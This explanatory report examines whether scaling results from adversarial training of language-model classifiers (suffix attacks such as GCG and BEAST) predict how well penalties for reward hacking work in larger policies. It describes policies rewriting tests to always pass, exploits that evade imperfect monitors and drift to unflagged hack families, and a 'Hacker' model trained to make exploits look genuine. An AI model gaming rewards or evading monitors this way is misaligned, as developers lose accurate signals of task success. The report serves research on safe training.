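# Does adversarial training's scaling record predict how well penalties for reward hacking will work in larger models?

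## Adversarial training, reward hacking and the comparison between them

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, label them with the correct answers, and train the model on them. Hack penalties are a newer method for language models, which sometimes earn a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When a detector catches this, developers deduct points. Both methods correct failures after a search finds them. Researchers have measured how the effects of adversarial training change as language models grow, but hardly any comparable measurements exist for hack penalties. How well the results for adversarial training can predict those for hack penalties depends on how alike the two methods are.

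### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model err while the right answer stays the same. For instance, a language model can be used as a spam filter that labels emails as spam or legitimate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) includes a test email that advertises life insurance and ends with a string of junk text beginning "Final classifier ampa finish". A human reader still sees an advertisement. If the filter labels the email correctly without the junk text but wrongly with it, the email with the junk text is an adversarial example.

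The attacker searches for junk text that makes the filter err. The simplest search draws ten tokens at random, runs the filter, and repeats until the filter errs or the budget runs out. Tokens are the words or word fragments in which a language model reads text. Stronger searches use the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would alter the chance of an error. Researchers call the limits on the attacker the threat model. For example, one threat model allows the attacker to add ten tokens at the end of the email and change nothing else, while another allows ten tokens at the beginning. A defence that works under one may fail under the other.

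The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. If a filter labels 950 of 1,000 emails correctly and the attack flips 190 of those, the rate is 20%. The rate excludes the 50 emails that the filter already had wrong, because those errors reflect a lack of ability and don't measure robustness.

Adversarial training repeats this search in a loop. Developers attack a sample of the training emails, add the successful attacks to a pool with their original labels, train the model on a mixture of clean and attacked emails, and then attack the updated model. Labelling the attacked emails takes almost no work, because adding a few junk words to an advertisement does not change what kind of email it is. Two of the tasks in Howe and colleagues' study are constructed so that attacks cannot change the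 correct label, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand.

Sample efficiency describes how few examples a model needs to reach a given level of robustness, and compute efficiency describes how little computation it needs. Larger models do more computation per example, so a larger model can easily be more sample-efficient than a smaller one but less compute-efficient.

### Rewards, hacks and penalties

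Reinforcement learning supplies scores where adversarial training supplies answers. The model in training, called the policy, produces an output, a scoring program returns a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In a widely used version for language models, group relative policy optimization, the policy produces several outputs for the same prompt. The update then depends on how each output compares with its group:

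advantage = (reward of this output − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The formula has no term for how an output got its score.

That matters because the proxy reward, the score used in training, only stands in for the true reward, which measures what the developer wanted. In most real tasks the true reward is hard or impossible to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both can be computed exactly. The policy receives some numbers, a target, and two program files. One file has a blank for an arithmetic expression that must reach the target using each number once, and the other file tests the expression. The proxy reward is 1 if the test reports success, and the true reward is 1 if the expression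 solves the original puzzle. If the policy rewrites the test to always report success instead of solving the puzzle, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, which the paper defines as a reward hack.

A hack family is a group of hacks that work the same way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same puzzle and distinguishes several families: replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting only the check on how often each number appears, and swapping the puzzle for an easier one.

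A monitor is a program or model that reads training outputs and flags suspected hacks. For the arithmetic puzzle, comparing files is enough. For less clear-cut tasks, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a second language model as a judge, and also a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. These monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest outputs. Wong and colleagues typically set the threshold to flag about 5% of honest outputs in a validation set.

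The hack penalty is the deduction that follows a flag. Khalifa and colleagues give an output a reward of 1 if it passes the test honestly, 1 − p if it passes by a hack, and 0 if it fails the test, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Under this rule a detected hack still earns more than an honest failure, which makes the size of the penalty important. Write s for the chance that an honest attempt passes and q for the chance that the monitor flags a hack. Leaving mistaken flags aside, an honest attempt earns s on average and a hack earns 1 − qp, so honest attempts pay better only when

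qp > 1 − s

For a policy that solves 40% of its puzzles under a monitor that catches every hack, the penalty has to exceed 0.6. If the monitor catches only half the hacks, the penalty has to exceed 1.2, which is more than the whole reward. A larger policy will usually solve more puzzles, and this higher solve rate s lowers the penalty required. But its hacks may also be harder for the monitor to catch, and a lower catch rate q raises the penalty required. These opposing effects suggest why the effect of size is hard to guess, though the arithmetic leaves out most of what happens in training.

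Monitors also do not miss hacks at random, so a single value of q cannot describe every family of hacks. If a monitor does not flag a family, q is zero for that family and no penalty, however large, changes the reward. Ward and colleagues deliberately built such a monitor, which flags only tests that always pass. A penalty that relies on a monitor like this can push the policy from the flagged family into an unflagged one.

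### The comparison, part by part

The idea that reward hacking is a problem of adversarial robustness predates the present experiments. The Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI wrote in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning a main AI system rely on helper systems, whose weaknesses the main system may exploit. Howe, Zając and colleagues, in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), describe training a "student" model against the output of a "teacher", such as a reward model, and suggest that better robustness would reduce reward hacking.

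| Part | Adversarial training | Hack penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A search procedure outside the model | The policy itself, by trial and error during training |
| Exploit | An altered input on which the model errs | An output that earns proxy reward without doing the task |
| Search procedure | Random or gradient-guided changes within a fixed threat model | Sampling outputs and reinforcing the high-scoring ones, using any action the environment permits |
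| Label | The correct answer, which the attack leaves unchanged | The verdict of a monitor that makes mistakes |
| Training signal | The right answer for every attacked input | A lower reward, with no indication of what a right output would be |
| Measure of success | Attack success rate | Share of outputs with high proxy reward and low true reward, where anyone can compute the latter |

The difference in the first row probably weakens the analogy most. In adversarial training, the growing model is the defender, and researchers choose the attack separately. Under a hack penalty, the policy is both the model developers want to correct and the one that finds the exploits, so making it larger strengthens both sides. In the student-and-teacher picture, the model that needs robustness is the teacher. A finding that larger models defend themselves better would therefore favour larger monitors,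 but it would not show what happens when only the policy grows.

The difference in the label row also matters. When a junk suffix makes the filter misclassify an input, the input still has the correct label, so the next round of training corrects the error. But when the monitor misses a hack, the hack gets full reward, and the next update makes it more common.

Some designs reintroduce an outside attacker. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a separate model, the Hacker, whose training reward is the proxy reward plus a weighted term, log A, where A is a second model's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. The term is close to zero for a convincing response and strongly negative for a suspicious one, so training favours exploits that look innocent. The Hacker makes this design more like adversarial training,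 but the label of a response as genuine or hacked is still an estimate.

The analogy may also hold for only some hacks. Beren Millidge's *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025) separates complex hacks from simple ones. His example of a complex hack is an odd sequence of moves in an Atari game that overflows a buffer in the emulator and yields an enormous score. It works nowhere else, and Millidge expects larger models trained on more varied tasks to settle on such tricks less often, much as they overfit less. Editing a test file so that every test passes is a simple hack. It takes few words to describe, works in nearly every coding environment, and is often simpler than the task, so neural networks' general bias towards simple solutions favours the hack. Millidge offered this as early thinking, without experiments. If he is right, the junk suffix resembles the complex hacks that scale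 would have reduced anyway, while the hacks that trouble developers of coding models are mostly simple.

### The inference and the claims inside it

The argument being tested is that larger models learn defences from fewer adversarial examples, and a penalized hack is much like an adversarial example, so penalizing detected hacks should work at least as well in larger policies as in small ones. "Work" covers three different claims here, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

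Larger policies might need fewer examples, which for a hack penalty means fewer flagged outputs before the policy stops hacking. This would help a lot where people have to review transcripts by hand, but little where the monitor is a cheap program and computation is the main expense. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines "effort to target" in a way that suits both cases, as the amount of safety-training data or computation needed to bring the rate of violations below a fixed level.

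Another possible claim is that larger policies end with a lower failure rate once training has levelled off. Faster improvement does not guarantee this. For example, a large model might fall to a 10% failure rate after three rounds and stay there, while a small one takes ten rounds to reach 10% and then continues down to 5%. The final failure rate is harder to measure with hack penalties, because the monitor's count of hacks falls to zero both when the policy stops hacking and when it hacks only in ways the monitor misses, and only the true reward can distinguish the two cases.

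The remaining claim is that larger policies gain wider protection from corrective training, meaning fewer failures of kinds that never appeared in it. For a spam filter, these would involve new attacks or threat models, and for a policy under a hack penalty, they would be the hack families that the monitor misses. Developers need this claim to hold more than the others, since they rarely have a monitor without blind spots. The adversarial-training evidence is also most mixed on this claim. Howe and colleagues found that larger models' defences transferred to some unfamiliar attacks but not to others.

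### Why developers care about the answer

Reward hacking is still a problem in the training of the most capable models. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) write that the AI industry has no general solution to it, and they expect it to become harder to remove as models get smarter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said something similar about its own training in September 2026.

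Experiments on countermeasures to reward hacking mostly use small models. Wong and colleagues trained a single policy of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) ten times in each condition, with different random seeds. Repeating runs like this would be very expensive at the frontier. They hope their recommendations will apply to production-scale training, but warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. The reinforcement-learning experiments of Ward and colleagues stop at 8 billion parameters. Anyone who adopts a hack penalty on this evidence is making an assumption, stated or not, about how the results change with scale.

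Such views can be badly wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests of a different countermeasure, fine-tuning a model on labels it helped generate. The method suppressed reward hacking in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it suppressed hacking in no runs and made it worse on average. The 70-billion test was small, with ten runs for each type of misbehaviour, and it didn't involve a penalty, so the result is only a warning about hack penalties.

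Canale gives a mathematical reason to expect errors in this direction. Suppose the effort of correcting a model is a sum of parts, one for each kind of failure, and each part grows as a fixed power of model size N. The part with the largest exponent may be negligible in small models, but it eventually makes up most of the total. With invented numbers, let the effort be 100·N^0.5 + N^1.5, with N in billions of parameters. The second term contributes about 1% of the total at 1 billion parameters, half at 100 billion, and about 91% at a trillion. A developer who fitted a single power law to models of 1 and 8 billion parameters would get an exponent of about 0.53, and would underestimate the effort at a trillion parameters by a factor of nearly nine. The effort in real training may not be such a simple sum, and better methods could change the exponents. But if the effort grows faster with policy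 size for some hack families than for others, a penalty may seem to take little effort at 4 billion parameters because the slow-growing families still account for most of it.

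## Adversarial training across model sizes: the FAR.AI study

The main evidence that larger language models learn defences from fewer adversarial examples comes from one project at FAR.AI. The team released its first results in 2024 and a larger, partly redesigned study in 2025, which Howe and colleagues describe as the first large public investigation of how language models' robustness changes with scale. In both versions, larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given attack success rate. The versions differ on whether the training helps larger models more or only preserves an advantage they already had. This difference matters for reward hacking penalties because a larger policy may not start with an advantage.

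### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens. These models are weak by current standards, but they differ in little besides size, which makes them useful for studying scale. Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that scores only two labels. The classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. The team fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of a task before attacking it.

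The other family, Qwen2.5, was close to the state of the art when the team chose it. The team attacked Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and adversarially trained those up to 7 billion. Qwen's developers did not release the training data, and they trained the models in several further stages. The team estimated that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion. Differences between Qwen models are therefore harder to attribute to size alone.

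The study has six classification tasks. The accuracies below are worst-case figures for Pythia before any attack.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings in the prompt are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
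| WordLength | Whether the first of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot replies is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |

On the first four tasks even the smallest classifier does well, so the team could compare robustness across all model sizes without also comparing ability. Helpful and Harmless are much harder, and the smallest model does only a little better than chance on them. The team also varied attack strength by task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. In the tests before adversarial training, for example, the main attack ran for ten iterations on Spam and only two on Harmless. The same attack success rate on two tasks therefore does not indicate the same robustness.

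In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, the model writes text in response to harmful requests. An attack succeeds if it gets the model to answer a request it had refused before. There is no label to compare the replies with, so another language model, GPT-4o, judges them. Size is hard to separate from ability on this task, because the smallest Qwen model handled only 55.6% of the requests properly before any attack, against 98.1% for the largest. This is the main reason the study concentrates on classifiers.

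All three attacks add a suffix to the prompt. RandomToken searches at random for a ten-token suffix. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to find replacements that push the model towards the wrong label. BEAST, which needs no gradients, builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the most promising partial suffixes at each step.

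### Robustness before adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 123.7 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because larger models had generated much of Qwen's training text.

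Some of this unevenness is chance. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, and also started it from different snapshots of the same Pythia model, all saved in the last 3% of its original training. Robustness varied widely across the snapshots, even though they should have been nearly interchangeable. The choice of seed or snapshot could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The researchers explain that training can produce many different solutions that work about equally well on clean inputs, but only some of these also withstand attacks, and model size has little influence on which one results.

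FAR.AI ran the snapshot test only on models up to about 1 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained each size just once, so nobody can check how much the results would have changed with a different run from scratch. The reversal on Spam may therefore be partly due to chance. Even so, a developer who trains one large model faces the same chance variation and cannot count on size to ensure a good result.

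The StrongREJECT results are more regular, with larger Qwen models doing better both before and after the attack. But the developer had already safety-trained those models, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifier, the 20,000 clean examples and an empty pool. In the 2025 version, each round has four steps:

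1. The program picks 200 clean examples and attacks them, aiming at the model as it currently stands.
2. It adds the 200 attacked examples to the pool, with their original labels.
3. It draws 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data, and trains the model on them.
4. It saves a copy of the model for later tests, and the next round begins.

Each round uses 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 are attacked. The first round uses 200 attacked and 800 clean examples, the second 400 and 600, the third 600 and 400, and every later round 800 and 200. From the fifth round on, the pool holds more than 800 attacked examples, so the program ranks them by how recent they are and how badly the model currently does on them, then samples more heavily from the top. An example ranked about 140 places above another is twice as likely to be chosen.

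Aiming at the current model matters because old attacks go stale. Once a model has learned to ignore one sort of junk text, more of the same teaches it little, and a new search turns up whatever still works. The search also gets harder as the model improves. With a fixed attack strength, the team found, the attack would hardly ever succeed in later rounds. They therefore raised the number of GCG iterations over the run:

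iterations in round r = 8 + 56 × r / R

where R is the total number of rounds. A model of about 1 billion parameters trains for eight rounds, so it faces 15 iterations in the first, 36 in the fourth and 64 in the last. Smaller models get more rounds and larger models fewer, because the team wanted to spend similar amounts of computation at each size. They set limits, however, of 60 rounds for the smallest models and five for the largest.

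Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Those rounds used 1,000 newly attacked examples and 5,000 training examples in all, a quarter as many as the original fine-tuning set contained. Howe and colleagues also gave Pythia's Spam classifiers a small, fixed amount of adversarial training, which took 0.001% of the computation used to train the original language model. This reduced one attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed level or improved.

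### Fewer rounds but more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate, and since every round uses 1,000 training examples, they also needed fewer examples. Howe and colleagues report that scale improves sample efficiency but worsens compute efficiency, because larger models used more compute per round and needing fewer rounds didn't fully offset this.

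The cost per round follows from a standard approximation. Running a model forwards over one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and the backward pass that computes the gradients takes about four more. Both the search for attacks and the training consist of such passes. If the number of examples and the strength of the attack are held constant, the cost of a round grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and the total cost is roughly

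cost = constant × N × rounds needed

A model ten times larger must therefore reach the target in a tenth of the rounds to use the same amount of computation. If a small model takes 30 rounds, the larger one must take three. If it takes six, it uses a fifth as many examples as the small model but twice the computation.

The 2024 design allows a similar calculation with real model sizes. Its training set began with 2,000 clean examples and grew by 200 attacked ones each round, so later rounds took more compute. With batches of eight examples, four rounds take 1,250 batches and eight rounds take 2,900. Multiplying by the number of parameters gives about 56 billion parameter updates for a model of 44.7 million parameters trained for four rounds, and about 51 billion for one of 17.6 million trained for eight. The larger model is two and a half times the size, so even with half the rounds it needs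 about 9% more compute, not counting the compute used to generate the attacks.

A third measure, adversarial training compute as a share of original training compute, makes larger models look better again. Every Pythia model was originally trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so its original training compute is also proportional to N. A round at a given attack strength therefore uses the same share at every size, and a model that needs fewer rounds uses a smaller share overall. A developer who has already trained a large model might care most about this measure. One who is choosing between a large and a small model for the same job would look at the absolute compute, which is lower for the small model.

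In this study, Canale's "effort to target" therefore falls with model size when measured in examples but rises when measured in computation. Howe and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that needing fewer examples matters most when producing the attacks is the bottleneck, as when people write them by hand. Under a hack penalty, however, the policy generates its own examples, and a larger policy uses more computation for each one.

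The schedule of attack strength also complicates the comparison of rounds. GCG reaches 64 iterations in the last round of every run, but the largest models have only five rounds and the smallest have 60. In round five, the largest models therefore train against 64 iterations, a model of about 1 billion parameters against 43, and the smallest against about 13. Larger models get stronger attacks sooner and probably learn more from each round, so part of their apparent sample efficiency may come from the schedule. The schedule is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the 2024 experiments every size trained against the same ten-iteration version of GCG, and the larger models still improved in fewer rounds.

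### Whether larger models benefit more

In 2024 the team's main finding was that larger models respond substantially better to adversarial training, and the post announcing the results also said that they "benefit more" from such defences than small ones. The team revised this finding in its 2025 paper, which reports that large and small models benefit proportionally. Where large models start out more robust, they keep that advantage, but adversarial training does not increase it.

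This is compatible with the finding on sample efficiency. Even if the training helps every size equally, larger models would need fewer rounds if they start with a lower attack success rate. The 2025 paper plots attack success on a logit scale, which shows changes in the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. As an invented example, suppose that each round divides the odds of a successful attack by three for small and large models alike, and that the large model starts with a 50% attack success rate and the small one with 90%.

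| Rounds completed | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.2% |

The large model reaches 10% in two rounds and the small one in four, but both learn at the same rate. The small model stays two rounds behind, and the gap between them is constant on the odds scale. In percentage points, the gap grows from 40 to 50 after the first round and later shrinks to 9, so a reader who looks only at the early rounds on a percentage chart could conclude that the large model was gaining more.

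This may account for some of the difference between the two versions, but the experiments changed as well.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models in adversarial training | Pythia, about 7 million to 1 billion parameters | Pythia, 7.6 million to 11.6 billion, and Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion to 7 billion |
| Training set | 2,000 clean examples plus 200 attacked ones for each round so far | 1,000 examples each round |
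| Attacked share | 9% with the first 200 attacked examples, 50% after ten additions | 20% in the first round, 80% from the fourth |
| GCG iterations in training | 10 throughout | Rising from 8 to 64 |
| Length of training | 10 or 30 rounds | 5 to 60 rounds, depending on size |

The share of attacked examples in the training data is a notable difference between the 2024 and 2025 versions. In the 2024 design, models trained mostly on clean emails and reviews for the first few rounds. Small models might have needed more attacked examples before they improved, in which case the higher share in 2025 would have helped them catch up. This is a guess, because neither version varied the share while keeping the rest of the design fixed. The 2025 version's wider range of model sizes and second model family are better reasons to prefer its result.

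The 2024 version also reported that larger models ended up more robust. After 30 rounds, attack success rates seemed to level off at lower values for larger models. Howe and colleagues cautioned that the larger models had used more computation, and that showing small models could not get as far would require training them for many more rounds. The 2025 study extended the GCG training of the smallest models to 60 rounds, but the amounts of computation were still far from equal. By the approximation above, five rounds at 11.6 billion parameters used over a hundred times as much computation as 60 rounds at 7.6 million. The rising attack strength also makes it harder to tell when a model has levelled off. The 2025 paper does not list different final levels among its five main results.

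The study therefore supports the claim that larger models need fewer corrective examples, though much of that result may be because they started out more robust. It remains unclear whether they end with a lower failure rate. Whether they gain wider protection depends on how they handle attacks absent from training.

The head start is the part of this result least likely to carry over to hack penalties. Larger classifiers were often harder to fool even before adversarial training. The equivalent would be for a larger policy to hack less before anyone penalizes it, but there is reason to doubt that it will, since a more capable policy may be better at finding the flaw in a test. If the columns in the invented example are swapped, so that the large policy hacks in 90% of its outputs and the small one in 50%, the same proportional benefit leaves the large policy two rounds behind. A developer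 who remembered only that larger models need fewer examples would wrongly expect it to be ahead.

The supply of examples would also differ. Howe and colleagues' program produced 200 attacked examples in every round, regardless of the model's state. With a hack penalty, the monitor can flag only the hacks that the policy produces, so a policy that has nearly stopped hacking gets very few corrections, even if its remaining hacks are serious. The number of training rounds may therefore be a poor guide to how many corrections a policy has received.

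### Limits of the study

The main limitation is that the adversarial training results come from classifiers. A spam filter returns one of two labels, and its errors are easy to recognize, whereas a policy that writes programs has far more possible outputs, and much of the difficulty is telling a hack from an honest solution. Howe and colleagues had good reason to choose classifiers. Only the Qwen models with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 90% on StrongREJECT before the attack, so using models that write text would have left a narrow range of sizes to study. The researchers say their first results on such models look similar to those on classifiers, and they call for tests on more of them.

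Most of the classification tasks are also easy. Even the smallest Pythia model gets 98% of the emails right, so a larger model has little left to learn about spam except how to resist attacks. In reinforcement learning on hard problems, a larger policy improves at the task while the penalty is also changing its behavior, and the two effects are difficult to separate. The researchers mention the effect of task complexity on robustness as a question for later work.

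The compute measurements also depend on GCG, which needs a lot of compute to find adversarial examples. Methods that search for perturbations to the model's internal activations, rather than for tokens, need less. Howe and colleagues expect that such a method could shift the balance between the compute needed for attack and for defence. It would reduce the compute used in adversarial training, but larger models would still be at a disadvantage if the compute per round grew in proportion to model size. The result would reverse only if the number of rounds fell faster than model size rose.

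## How the same models fared against new attacks and stronger attackers

Because a spam filter trained against one attack may face others, Howe and colleagues tested their adversarially trained classifiers on attacks not used in training. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier round of these tests, in which protection transferred to similar attacks, and more strongly in larger models. The 2025 tests covered more kinds of change in the attack, and larger models had a clear advantage in only one of them.

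### Longer and weaker suffix attacks

The smallest change was to run the same attack for longer. The classifiers had trained against GCG, the gradient-guided search for a junk suffix, with at most 64 iterations, and the team then attacked them with 128. Models of every size kept their protection, and further training helped them at similar rates. Larger Pythia models held their initial lead, while the Qwen2.5 models differed little from one another.

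A bigger change was the switch from GCG to BEAST, which also adds a suffix to the end of the prompt, but a longer one. To save time, the team ran BEAST with lower settings than the original BEAST paper used, which made it the weaker of the two attacks. Models trained only on GCG also resisted BEAST, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG, and they were still improving when training stopped. Model size made no difference to how much of the protection carried over.

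### Training on a weak attack

The results changed when the team trained on a weak attack, the purely random search RandomToken, and tested on a strong one. One RandomToken try takes far less compute than an iteration of GCG, so the team allowed over a thousand tries per email at the start of training and about two thousand by the end. The smallest models trained for up to 250 rounds.

When GCG then attacked these models, it succeeded against the small ones less than 75% of the time, down from more than 95%. The large ones improved little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models detect attacks by simple rules. They think a model that fails almost every time can improve just by seeing many examples that end in strange text, even random text, while a larger model has less to learn from such examples and needs to train on more sophisticated attacks. They did not test this explanation.

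Percentages could exaggerate the difference, since a rate that starts at 95% has more room to fall. A drop from 95% to 75% cuts the odds of a successful attack from 19 to 3, a factor of about six. For a large model that starts at 50%, an equal cut in the odds would bring the rate down to about 14%. Canale reanalysed the released data for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and found that none reached that level after training on RandomToken. GCG's lowest success rates across four tasks were between 15% and 35%. After training on GCG itself, the rate fell to 10% in all 16 runs on the Spam task. Within this range of sizes, using a larger model did not make up for weak training examples.

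### Moving the junk text

All of these tests put the junk text at the end of the prompt. The team also changed the threat model by moving the junk text. In one version, GCG could insert its ten tokens 90% of the way through the email or review. In one altered review, which praises the television comedy *Mr. Bean*, the nonsense appears shortly before the end. A human reader would skip it there as easily as in the last line.

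Large models kept most of their protection against this attack. Small models improved more slowly as training went on, or stopped improving. This is the best evidence in the study that larger models gain wider protection from the same kind of training. Gleave, a co-author of the study, cited it in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) as a reason to choose a larger model even if it is not much more robust to begin with.

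How large a model must be for its protection to carry over to new attacks depends on the task. On Spam, protection carried over to the new position in every Qwen model the team trained, including the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters. On Harmless, the harder task of comparing chatbot replies, it did not carry over in the 0.5-billion model. If harder tasks require larger models, the size at which a spam filter's protection carries over is a poor guide to the size a coding model would need.

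When the team moved the junk text to the front of the prompt, no model of any size resisted it reliably. On Spam, the plotted success rates for this attack run from about 50% to 95%, compared with about 5% to 90% for junk text inserted near the end. This attack takes a lot of compute, because a language model reads from left to right and can reuse its calculations only for the text before the first changed token, which leaves nothing to reuse when the change is at the front. The team therefore ran the test with only one random seed, and on Spam with no Pythia model above 2.6 billion parameters. One seed is too few to rank the sizes, given how much robustness varied between seeds in the earlier tests, but chance is less likely to explain why all of them failed.

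Howe and colleagues suggest from the two results that models generalize further from their training as they grow, so a large enough model might also resist the attack at the front. That is possible, but the fact that these models resisted the attack near the end and not at the front does not show how far larger models would generalize.

The position of the junk text may also affect the attack's strength. In a model that processes text from left to right, later tokens cannot change the internal representations of earlier ones. Junk at the end therefore leaves the representation of the email unchanged, and a model can resist the attack by giving the last few tokens little weight. Junk at the front can affect the representation of every word that follows. The attack at the front may therefore be more powerful as well as less familiar, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

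Language models show similarly uneven results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computation to attack, but the benefit of size differed between GCG and another method, JailBroken, and resistance to jailbreaks did not improve to match the extra computation. These models had only their developer's usual post-training, so the result is about size alone, not about how adversarial training transfers.

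### How success grows with attack compute

An attacker can also simply spend more. The effect of this was much more regular than the effect of model size. If p is the attack success rate and C is the computation spent on attacking each input, the results lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The slope a measures how much extra computation helps the attacker, since ten times the computation multiplies the odds by 10 to the power a. With an invented slope of 0.5, the odds would be multiplied by about 3.2. An attack that starts with a 2% chance of success would then improve as follows.

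| Attack compute | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 × | 2% |
| 10 × | 6% |
| 100 × | 17% |
| 1,000 × | 39% |
| 10,000 × | 67% |

While successes are rare, the success rate grows in proportion to C to the power a. Once they are common, the failure rate shrinks at the same pace. The line has no ceiling below 100%, so if it continued indefinitely, a sufficiently patient attacker would break any of these models, and robustness would only affect how much effort that took.

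The team measured C as a share of the computation used for the model's original training, so a given number of GCG iterations gives the same C for every size of Pythia model. By this measure, larger models often had a smaller slope even before adversarial training, meaning attackers gained less from each increase in computation. But size hardly changed the slope for GCG on the two tasks about comparing passwords and word lengths, and BEAST's slope on Spam was steeper against larger Pythia models.

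### Attack compute against defence compute

To see which side gains more from computation, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. For each model size they plotted the attack compute needed per input against the compute the defender had spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line of slope s means that

attack compute needed = constant × (defence compute)^s

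At a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. The measured slope was below 1 at every model size. If the slope were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the attacker's by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The defender would need four times as much compute to double the attacker's, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold.

This slope is related to the one in the log-odds formula, although a defender wants this one to be high and the log-odds slope to be low. Suppose, as a simplification, that the odds of success grow as C^0.5 with attack compute C and shrink as D^0.25 with defence compute D. To keep the odds constant, C must then grow as D^(0.25/0.5), which is D^0.5, the slope in the illustration. If both sides double their compute, the odds rise by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and a 2% success rate becomes about 2.4%. In the study's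 own data, attacks on models of a fixed size also succeed more often when both sides double their compute.

The 2024 version of the study was slightly more favourable to defenders. It found rough parity between attackers and defenders for some tasks and model sizes and an advantage for attackers in others, and Gleave told his audience that a developer could double the attacker's cost by doubling the spending on adversarial training. The 2025 results are less favourable to defenders, and they get worse when the attacker uses a method or position that the model did not train on, so the imperfect transfer described above also makes defence more expensive.

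The two sides also start from very different amounts of compute. In the 2025 plot for Spam, defence compute runs from about a ten-thousandth to a hundredth of the original training compute, and attack compute per input runs from about a hundred-millionth to a millionth. Gleave called this gap of several orders of magnitude a big problem. The gap partly reflects the units, because the defender trains once while the attacker uses more compute on every input. With a 10,000-fold gap and a 2% success rate, the attacker would match the defender's compute after 10,000 inputs, with about 200 successes. That many successes might be tolerable for a spam filter but not for a model that could explain how to build a weapon.

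### Why larger models might still favour the defender

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defence could win eventually. A slope below 1 describes the effect of continuing to train one model. Moving to a larger model shifts the whole line. When defence compute and protection are both measured as shares of the original training compute, the larger model needs less defence compute for the same protection. If each increase in size keeps shifting the line this way, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

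This conclusion extrapolates a trend, and Canale's reanalysis suggests how far that trend would have to continue. He fixed his method before examining the outcomes, then measured the total compute needed to bring GCG's success rate on Spam down to 10%. That compute grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of original training compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% at 2.6 billion parameters. The decline supports Howe and colleagues, but it is slow, with the share changing as model size to the power −0.40. Cutting the share by another factor of ten would take a model about 300 times larger, or roughly 800 billion parameters. Closing a hundredfold gap between defence and attack in this way would take a model 100,000 times larger.

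Even this pace may be too optimistic. As Canale points out, the uneven training schedule plausibly inflated the compute used for the smaller models, making compute appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The four smallest sizes shared a schedule, but they are too few to estimate the exponent precisely, and it could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

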